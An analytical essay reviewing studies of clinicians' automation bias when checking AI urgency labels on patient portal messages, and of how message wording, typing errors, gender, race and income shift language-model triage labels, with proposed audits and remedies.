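Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes: following wrong advice, and failing to act because nothing prompted the person to. A wrong "non-urgent" label can cause either. A nurse may read the message and agree with the label, or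 she may only skim the message because it isn't flagged.

People checking a tool's labels miss more errors when the tool is usually right. In the system at the standard, 734 of the 750.5 unflagged messages are non-urgent, so a nurse checking them sees about 44 correct labels for every wrong one. Agreeing with the label is nearly always right and is also the quickest choice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows how much a trusted label can distort judgement. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but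 only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from that early trust.

Heavy workloads and tight deadlines also make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. The pattern was less simple in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI by moving their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38.

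Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger when the experts were short of time. The 7% understates the problem for a reviewer, because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right and nobody needed to resist it.

### Persuasive reasons

Evidence is mixed on whether a fluent explanation makes a wrong label more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

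When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses adopted the top one 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. They adopted the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning helps physicians find errors. Their figures don't support this well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The model was also wrong on different numbers of cases in each format, so the groups didn't face the same errors. Still, the result suggests that long explanations don't always mislead. The ranked list misled radiologists the most, perhaps because it looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

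People also seem to defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A nurse may accept the label on an ambiguous message such as "I just feel off" because she has nothing to check it against, rather than out of carelessness.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Several recent trials gave clinicians wrong output and measured what they did with it. Most concern diagnosis.

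In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of them the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

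The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of their recommendations were flawed, so the loss on those cases was presumably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

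In this trial, doctors with 20 hours of training still showed automation bias, even with more than 12 minutes for each case. A nurse sorting messages may have half a minute. Both groups had the training, so the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in November 2026, tested whether doctors notice when a tool stops working. According to Neely, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy dropped from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

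This is a problem for any clinic that expects its staff to report a failing model. But if the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, the physicians still reached the right answer 58% of the time, so they overruled it far more often than they recognised that it was failing.

Doctors also notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that doctors assembled from standard templates or that a language model drafted, and analysed 117 of them. Doctors edited 48 of the model's 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record didn't support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

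A wrong triage label is more like the abbreviations than like an invented statement. It is short, familiar and looks as if it belongs, whereas an invented statement gives the doctor something to question. However, none of the final records written for physicians in the trial contained a discrepancy that the assessors rated as seriously consequential, so doctors may let harmless errors through more readily than dangerous ones.

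Ashoo describes a September 2026 experiment in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from a randomised crossover trial in pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

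The model's error rate of 2.3% is almost the same as the share of wrong labels in the unflagged pile at the Medicaid study's standard. Most of the other experiments used far more errors than a clinic would see. These pathologists did not do badly, so a usually correct tool does not always make people agree with it too readily. But they could check each prediction against the full evidence, the tissue itself, while a triage nurse has only what the patient chose to write and whatever is in the chart.

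### Giving up a right answer

Human checking fails when a reviewer notices a problem but defers to the model anyway. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this deference in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answer with its cited sources and let them change their answers. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

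Physicians were more accurate overall after seeing the model's answer, but less accurate when the model was wrong and they needed to correct it. The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of these (52%) before seeing its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. They changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none of their initial wrong answers.

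When physicians thought that a cited source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The physicians judged the sources themselves, though, so some may have called a source supportive because the model's answer had already convinced them.

Legal worries could add to the pressure to defer to the model. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This probably matters less when a nurse raises a message's urgency, since an unnecessary callback rarely leads to a lawsuit. It could matter a great deal when she wants to downgrade a false alarm. If a team stops downgrading false alarms, its urgent queue soon becomes too long to be useful.

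### From drafts and diagnoses to labels

None of these studies examined clinicians checking urgency labels on patients' messages. The discharge trial concerns drafts, and most of the others concern diagnosis. The mammogram and heart-sound experiments are somewhat closer, because people had to accept or reject a short classification. *Black Box Warning* describes a similar, older example. A machine wrongly labeled some heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted the wrong label on a quarter of them. In 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs.

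The next table applies each study's rate of correction to the 16.5 missed messages. It assumes that staff read every message in time.

| What people checked | Wrong outputs put right or rejected | Messages still missed (of 16.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels of atrial fibrillation | 75% | 4.1 |
| Heart sounds, with the AI always wrong | 58% | 6.9 |
| Discharge summaries, both kinds of error combined | 55% | 7.5 |
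| Mammogram categories, very experienced readers | 46% | 9.0 |
| Answers to dermatology questions | 34% | 10.9 |
| Mammogram categories, inexperienced readers | 20% | 13.2 |
| Medical information, junior clinicians | 16% | 13.9 |

An overturn rate of 60% is therefore towards the optimistic end of the range, and only the rate for heart tracings comes near the 79% that a reviewer would need with GPT-5.5 in the Medicaid study. The tasks differ too much to predict from the table what a particular clinic would achieve.

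Some of the differences should make labels easier to check. A nurse only has to decide whether somebody should look sooner, not what is wrong with the patient. If she is unsure, she can mark the message urgent, which adds a few minutes of work. A radiologist who doubts a category has no equally safe default. Messages are also short, so rereading one takes less effort than checking a long summary against a chart.

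Other differences, however, suggest that people may miss more errors in practice than in experiments. Wrong labels are rarer in an inbox than in most experiments, and participants who know they are being studied may look harder for mistakes.

A label can also affect how much evidence against it turns up. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. Most gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them, whatever they thought of AI or of this system's reliability. Something similar could happen with messages, because staff open a message marked "non-urgent" later and read it faster, which gives them less chance of discovering that the label was wrong.

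### Having a person read first

The obvious remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to have the nurse judge the message herself before she sees the model's label.

In the heart-sound trial, forming their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians. In the last block, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The physicians in the dermatology study and the experts who estimated tumour cells also answered first, and both groups still changed some correct answers after seeing the AI's. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first might have prevented other reversals.

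Whether doctors consult AI before or after making their own assessment may matter less than people expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that independent assessment may also preserve doctors' skills, although it takes longer.

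A first read could work much better if the clinic didn't ask the nurse to reconsider, and instead treated a message as urgent whenever either she or the model labelled it urgent. A wrong "non-urgent" label then couldn't lead her to change a correct judgement. If the nurse missed 14% of urgent messages, the model missed 20%, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only about 2.3 messages per 1,000.

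That is too optimistic, because the model will probably also miss messages that look harmless to a nurse. The rule also adds the nurse's false alarms to the model's roughly 184. The clinic saves no reading time, since the nurse still reads every message without help. Some clinics may find the model worth paying for as a second reader, but most aren't buying one for that purpose.

### Warnings and traffic lights

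An easier approach is to show reviewers how far to trust each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who didn't see this information, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

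This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, but the remedy gave physicians new information as well as trying to change how they think. The light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so a red light meant that those models had rated the answer as doubtful. The trial can't separate the effect of this information from that of the benchmark figure. It also doesn't show what happens when all the models make the same mistake and the light is green.

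General warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* had 175 university students classify fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third received no such information. The study reports that warning people about errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. This result may not hold for a nurse who has seen the same warning every day for a year.

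### Measuring what reviewers miss

None of these trials tested random checks of the "non-urgent" pile, planted errors or feedback to reviewers, so these measures are harder to judge. One argument for them is that individual reviewers are poor at noticing a failing system. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* makes a similar argument about responsibility, saying that hospitals and developers can watch for malfunctions across many cases, while a doctor under time pressure sees one patient at a time.

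Rechecking a random sample of unflagged messages mostly measures how many urgent ones the system misses, because it catches few of them. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a week and its system performs at the standard. If a clinician rechecks a random tenth of the unflagged messages, that is 75 a week, and on average they include 1.65 of the 16.5 urgent messages the system missed. After four weeks, the clinician has checked 300 messages and found, on average, six or seven urgent ones, which is enough to show that the system is missing patients. The clinician shouldn't see the system's labels, or automation bias will affect the recheck too.

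To measure how often staff catch errors, the clinic puts invented urgent messages labeled "non-urgent" into the queue and counts how many labels the staff change. If they change 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range from about 46% to 72%. At those rates, for the system at the standard, staff would still miss between 4.6 and 8.9 urgent messages per 1,000.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the planted messages are. If the clinic writes textbook emergencies, staff will catch nearly all of them, and checking will look more reliable than it is. The discharge trial would similarly have looked excellent if it had counted only unsupported statements. The clinic can make better tests from real messages that the random checks have caught, after changing names and other identifying details. It also has to keep the number of planted messages small, because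 each one takes staff time away from real patients.

Giving reviewers these measurements as feedback could improve their reviewing. A nurse who wrongly accepts a "non-urgent" label may never find out, because the patient phones someone else or goes to an emergency department. Even a careful reviewer then sees a long record of apparently correct labels and has good reason to trust the next one. Telling her which wrong labels she accepted would correct that record. But the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had evidence against the AI's classifications from their own patients and still didn't learn much from it, so the feedback probably needs to identify the specific message and mistake.

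## Whether a patient's wording or identity changes the label

A nurse who checks a label sees only one version of the message, so she can't tell whether the model would have labelled the same symptoms differently if the patient had sounded calmer, typed more carefully or mentioned being homeless. Researchers can test this by rewriting the message and running the model again. Such changes do affect the labels, but the size and direction of the effect vary a lot between models. People who sort messages seem to react to writing style too, so they may not be a reliable safeguard against this kind of error.

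### Rewriting a message without changing its facts

Researchers take a message, change one thing that shouldn't matter and keep the clinical facts as they were. The message about the sore calf ("My calf is sore and a bit swollen. Can I still run tomorrow?") might become any of these:

| What changes | Rewritten message |
|---|---|
| Tone | My calf is really sore and it's a bit swollen too! Can I still run tomorrow? |
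| Typing | my calf is soer and a  bit swolen. can i still run tomorow |
| Stated identity | I'm a 34-year-old woman. My calf is sore and a bit swollen. Can I still run tomorrow? |

To test the effect of gender, researchers can compare the model's labels for the same message from a 34-year-old woman and a 34-year-old man, and count how often the label changes. Some labels change at random even when the message stays the same, so careful researchers also submit the original more than once. If 5 of 100 labels change when they resubmit the original messages and 12 change when they add typing errors, the typing errors account for about 7 of the 12 changes.

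A changed label isn't always a mistake, because rewriting a message can also change its medical meaning. "Really sore" could mean worse pain, and a woman of 34 may take a contraceptive pill that raises her risk of a blood clot. A nurse could have good reason to treat those versions differently.

### Typing errors, tone and gender in older models

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of rewriting about 200 messages. Some were questions attached to invented cancer records, and the rest were posts from a medical forum on Reddit. The researchers used GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. For each reply, the researchers recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test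 or referral.

The table shows how much seven of the rewrites raised the rate of changed advice about managing at home, compared with repeating the original message. The last column covers only patients who needed more care but whom the models switched to managing at home.

| Rewrite | Advice changed (percentage points) | Wrongly switched to managing at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
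| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Typing errors changed almost as many answers as swapping the patient's gender, but fewer of those changes wrongly reduced the recommended care. The typing errors seem to have made the advice less consistent without making it much more likely to understate the care needed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same across the rewrites, so improvements in other answers must have offset the new errors.

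After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Under most rewrites, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. When the researchers deleted every sign of gender and asked each model to guess it, the advice still differed between the patients the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men.

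One weakness affects all the study's tone and gender results. Llama-3-8B, a small model, rewrote the messages for these tests and also extracted the recommendations from the other models' replies. The researchers checked its output by hand but didn't ask physicians to judge the rewritten messages. Some answers may therefore have changed because the rewriting altered the facts in the message.

### The same rewrites with physicians for comparison

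*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) fills that gap with a larger benchmark. It has 6,232 scenarios, produced from 1,954 cases by swapping or removing gender and by making the wording more emotional or more hesitant. It doesn't test typing errors. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations. Three physicians judged each annotated scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. The reference label was the majority answer to the original version.

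GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original scenarios and the physicians on 90.5%. When the wording became more emotional, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Reddit posts fell by 10.1 points, from 89.9% to 79.8%. The 91.7% isn't directly comparable with the 79.8% because it includes exam-style cases that never received an emotional rewrite.

The physicians' accuracy on those posts also fell, from 88.1% to 83.1%, so emotional wording may have affected them about half as much as it affected GPT-4o. Part of their drop is artificial, though, because each physician's answer to an original message counted towards the majority vote that set the right answer, but their answers to the rewrites did not.

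The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. This removed many of the rewrites that had accidentally changed the message's medical meaning. The last column of the table gives the average change in accuracy on the remaining cases across all four rewrites.

| | Accuracy on original scenarios | Change on stable cases (percentage points) |
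|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

Changes in tone affected GPT-4o more than changes in gender, a difference that isn't visible in its average. Based on the published rates, it lost about 5.4 points with either emotional or hesitant wording, 2.1 points when the researchers removed the patient's gender and 1.4 when they swapped it.

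The table makes physicians look steadier than they are, because the researchers selected cases in which the physicians' answers were stable. This filter removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. Different physicians judged the two versions of each case, so some of the changes in their answers were ordinary disagreement. The benchmark is convincing evidence that models can change an answer when most physicians wouldn't, but weaker evidence of how much steadier physicians are. It includes no model newer than 2025.

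MedGemma lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy was also the lowest to begin with. A model that labelled every message "non-urgent" would give the same label however a message was worded, so stability is useful only if the model is also accurate.

MedGemma's results also show that a gap in accuracy between groups can be misleading. The model was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men at judging whether the patient needed a visit, which Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues describe as a female disadvantage. But after the swap, when the text described the same women as men, accuracy on their cases was still 5.5 points lower. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. The women's cases were probably harder for the model for some other reason.

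### Too little care or too much

The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, the rewrites shifted models' recommendations towards less care. In the 2026 benchmark, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse.

Two examples from the benchmark show that making a message more hesitant can lead models to recommend unnecessary care or to omit necessary care. One patient blamed a stomach ache on something spicy at lunch. For the hesitant version, all five models recommended a test or other resource that none had recommended for the original, although the physicians considered it unnecessary for both. The other patient was having cancer treatment and had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. In the hesitant version, little changed except that "difficulty" became "some difficulty" and the patient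 asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit and a test, both of which the physicians still wanted.

The studies used different models and ways of collecting answers, and the 2025 study focused on reductions in care, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues had warned in 2025 that they aimed to show that answers change, not that they always change in the same direction.

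A clinic could offset a steady tendency towards too little care by lowering the threshold for an urgent label. But if hesitant wording makes one patient's label too urgent and another's not urgent enough, the errors are harder to fix, because moving the threshold to correct one worsens the other.

### Race, income and other stated identities

Patients seldom state their race or income in a message, but software can pass the model any race or insurance type listed in their health record. In an April 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how such details affect decisions in emergency departments. They gave nine models 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Half of the cases were real and half invented, TechTarget reports, and one of the 32 versions stated no identity.

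UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias, Potential for Misdiagnosis and Patient* reports that models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, and that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend. Models were also more likely to recommend an MRI or CT scan for patients labelled high-income. The largest effect was on mental health assessments. Models recommended them about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

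Many of these errors were over-triage, which can still harm the patient. In a clinic's inbox, a model with the same tendency might send a transgender patient's question about stomach pain to the mental health team, which would delay care for the pain.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. The abstract doesn't give GPT-5's rate for patients with no stated identity. If GPT-5 recommended screening for nearly everyone, this result would show excessive screening more than bias.

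Other tests found smaller effects. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models gave 136,000 answers about patients with bowel complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control group, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If models recommended an assessment for 20% of the control group, they would recommend one for about 29% of Black unhoused patients.

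The direction of the bias also depends on the model. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude gave Black patients a worse outlook, while GPT-5.4's outlook didn't vary by race. Gemini showed the weakest effects overall, but it still showed some. A clinic that changes supplier may therefore exchange one bias for another, and an audit of the old model won't reveal the new bias.

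Returning to conventional machine learning is not an obvious solution either. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar kinds of patients better than conventional machine learning did in emergency triage, although they also found bias across sex and race.

### Where unequal errors come from

The text that language models learn from sometimes describes groups of people differently. If the word "transgender" often appears near discussions of mental health in that text, a model will tend to give mental health labels a higher probability when a message contains the word, whatever the patient's complaint. This is a plausible explanation for Omar's largest effect, though his tests measured the models' answers and not their causes.

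Writing style can also indicate which group a patient belongs to. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues cite earlier research that links hesitant and emotional wording to women's writing. A model that gives less weight to hesitant messages could therefore treat women worse even if it isn't given their gender. This is one reason deleting names and pronouns may not be enough to prevent bias.

Unusual phrasing can also change the label. A misspelling such as "swolen" may break into unfamiliar tokens with a weaker connection to blood clots than the normal spelling has. The effect on the probabilities may be small, but it can change the result when two labels are almost equally likely, so unclear messages are the most likely to change label. If one group's messages are shorter and leave out more, more of them will be unclear in this way, and a model with no prejudice could still make more mistakes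 on them.

A model can miss more urgent messages from one group of patients than another even when neither identity nor style affects the label. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* reports that non-White patients wrote more often about insurance, refills and chronic disease, while White patients wrote more about surgery. Suppose a model misses 20% of urgent problems that patients mention in refill requests and 5% of those they mention in messages about surgery. If refill requests make up 60% of one group's urgent messages and 30% of another's, and the rest concern surgery, the model misses 14% of the first group's urgent messages and 9.5% of the second's. Rewriting each message to change the patient's apparent identity or style would not reveal this gap, because the label would stay the same.

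### A changed label and a worse one

A study of patients with HIV shows why researchers disagree about what a changed label means. In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, researchers had models read patients' messages and label what was keeping each patient from taking their medicines. Adding descriptions of race and gender changed 19% of the labels from the team's best fine-tuned model and 18% of those from GPT-4.1. In 65% of the fine-tuned model's changes, the new label was "Social Situation".

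The researchers argue that this may be appropriate because stigma affects some groups more than others. That is a reasonable point about populations, but a label describes one patient's message. If the patient wrote only that the tablets cause nausea, adding the word "Black" is not evidence of a social problem, and a confident "Social Situation" label would be a hallucinated classification. A better use of the general pattern would be to ask the patient about stigma.

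To learn whether changed labels harm anyone, a clinic has to compare them with reference labels separately for each group. The most useful measure for safety is sensitivity, the share of urgent messages that the model flags. If sensitivity is 90% for one group and 80% for another, the model is twice as likely to miss an urgent message from the second group.

A clinic has to compare specificity as well as sensitivity across patient groups, because it could equalize sensitivity by making the model worse for everybody, or by flagging so many messages from one group that staff stop trusting those flags. Both measures also depend on fair reference labels. If the clinicians who write the labels underrate short messages, a model that does the same will look accurate.

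The bigger practical obstacle is the number of messages needed. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80%, a clinic needs about 200 urgent messages from each group. At the Medicaid study's prevalence of 8.25%, it would have to label about 2,400 messages per group to find them. HealthDay's *Factors identified in disparities of response to patient messages* (2026) reports that Black patients sent only 3.7% of the threads in a large Mass General Brigham study. A random sample there would need about 65,000 messages to include 2,400 from Black patients.

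A clinic can review fewer messages overall by sampling more heavily from smaller groups. It can also use rewriting tests, which need fewer messages because each message is compared with a rewritten version of itself. These tests can detect whether identity or tone changes a model's label, but only group error rates can show that patients in each group are equally safe.

### How people respond to writing style

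The Mass General Brigham study is also the best evidence on human sorting. Mitchell Tang and colleagues published it in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026 as *Care Team Response to Patient Portal Message Content and Writing Style*. They analysed 3,619,390 threads that patients started between 2021 and 2023, and found that clinicians replied more often to messages that opened with their name. Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of the threads, but the clinician the patient had written to replied to only 32.0%.

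The researchers adjusted for patients' health, the clinic, the clinician and the timing of each message. On that basis, the chance of getting any reply was 1.1 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients. The chance of a reply from the intended clinician was 3.7 points lower, a relative difference of 11.6%, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026).

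The researchers then used software to measure the content and style of about 990,000 English-language threads. It sorted messages into 20 topics and recorded their length, reading level, sentiment, punctuation, polite words and opening line. The researchers used a statistical method to estimate how much of each gap these features could explain. Suppose the share of messages without a greeting is 10 percentage points higher in one group, and lacking a greeting lowers the chance of a reply from the intended clinician by 5 points. Greetings would then explain half a point of the gap (0.10 × 5).

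| Gap in replies from the intended clinician | Explained by style | Explained by content |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 48.0% | 5.7% |
| Hispanic and White patients | 34.9% | Less than zero |
| High school and college education | 60.5% | 12.7% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 42.8% | 10.1% |

Style accounts for about 1.8 of the 3.7 points for Black patients. The negative figure for Hispanic patients means the gap would have been wider if they had written about the same topics as White patients.

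The intended clinician replied to 49.7% of threads of more than 200 words but only 21.0% of those with 25 words or fewer. Patients from marginalised groups were more likely to write short messages without question marks or exclamation marks. Messages containing "please" got a reply from the intended clinician 26.8% of the time, compared with 33.8% for other messages, perhaps because people often use the word in routine requests. The published summaries differ on reading level. Medical Economics reports that replies were most common for messages at a sixth- to ninth-grade level, while epocrates reports that reading level made no difference.

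In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor*, Tang attributes the pattern to staff having to judge messages quickly. That is plausible, but style and medical need are hard to separate here. A patient with a complicated problem usually needs more words to describe it, and 20 broad topics can't distinguish a mild blood pressure question from a worrying one. Some of the apparent effect of style may therefore come from staff responding correctly to detail. Opening with a doctor's name may also signal that the patient wants that doctor to reply. The study had no reference label for who should have replied, so we can't tell from it how many messages staff sent to the wrong person.

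*Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race* (Tang, Mishuris and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap at a different hospital, Boston Medical Center, where patients' incomes differ less by race than in most places. Across 57,704 threads, Black patients were 3.95 percentage points less likely than comparable White patients to hear from an attending physician and 3.01 points more likely to hear from a registered nurse. The researchers couldn't read the messages, so they couldn't tell whether writing style was the reason.

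*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which staff mis-triaged about a third of seriously ill patients. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority.

These results weaken the assumption that human sorting is neutral, but they don't show that a model would be fairer. Neither of the two rewriting studies by Gourabathina's group tested greetings or large differences in length, both of which matter a lot in the human data. Researchers could easily test whether greetings affect a language model's labels by adding and removing "Dear Dr. Tang".

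### Learning from past decisions

A hospital with years of messages might train a model on who replied to each one, since the existing records would save staff from labelling messages. The model would learn how staff respond to greetings and message length along with their medical judgement.

It could even exaggerate them. Suppose a very simple model learned only that staff replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with the clinician's last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. If the software forwarded any message with a predicted chance of a reply above 30%, it would forward every message that opened with the name and none without a greeting, turning a 13-point difference among staff into an absolute rule. A real model would use many other features, so the effect would be weaker, but any cut-off can magnify a modest preference.

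A study of emergency triage provides some evidence that models learn bias from past decisions. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on real emergency department data, then changed only the references to the patient's sex. The models rated women as less severely ill than men with otherwise identical clinical notes. Some of this difference may come from the models' original training, but it is what one would expect if they had learned from staff who underrated the severity of women's illnesses.

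Asking nurses to label messages for urgency, as Kaiser did for its classifier, is safer than taking labels from old replies, because the nurses have to answer the medical question directly. The patient's writing style can still influence their labels, since they read the patient's own words.

Human review may also work less well for some groups of patients. For example, a model might miss 10 of 100 urgent messages in standard English and 20 of 100 very short ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the misses in the first group but only 40% in the second, 4 and 12 urgent messages remain missed. Review has reduced misses in both groups, but patients who write briefly are now three times as likely to have an urgent message missed, up from twice as likely. No study seems to have measured whether reviewers correct labels less often for some groups. Automation bias could also lead reviewers to accept the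 model's unequal labels even when their own judgement would have been fairer.

### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest remedy is an instruction to the model. UCSF reports that in Omar's 2025 study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. The other third did not improve, and some bias may have remained in the cases that did. Prompts can have large effects on other faults. When Omar, Agbareia and colleagues inserted a made-up medical detail into cases, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, and one added prompt cut this to under 8%. They don't report a similar success against identity bias.

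Clinics can also withhold race, income and other details from the model when they are irrelevant to the message. This is sensible for facts the model would get only from the health record, but removing details from the patient's own text is riskier because the edit itself can change the answer. In the 2025 conversation tests, which measured diagnosis, swapping or removing gender narrowed some gaps between men and women but reduced accuracy by more than 7 points. In the 2026 benchmark, removing gender cut DeepSeek's average of sensitivity and specificity on whether a patient needed a visit from 0.81 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Age and sex can also be medically important, as they are for the sore calf.

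Fine-tuning on good local labels improves accuracy in many tests, but it doesn't necessarily make a model's labels depend less on the patient's identity. In the HIV study, adding race and gender changed the fine-tuned model's labels about as often as it changed GPT-4.1's.

Tang and colleagues suggest changing the messages instead. A portal could ask every patient the same short questions, so that brief and fluent writers would supply similar facts, or AI could summarise the clinical content before anyone sorts the message. Structured questions look more promising because they can also recover facts that patients would otherwise leave out. But they might discourage patients who find forms difficult or don't read English well, who are among those the change should help. A summary can't add missing facts, and because it rewords the message, it could also lose a patient an appointment if a phrase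 like "some difficulty" can do so for a cancer patient.

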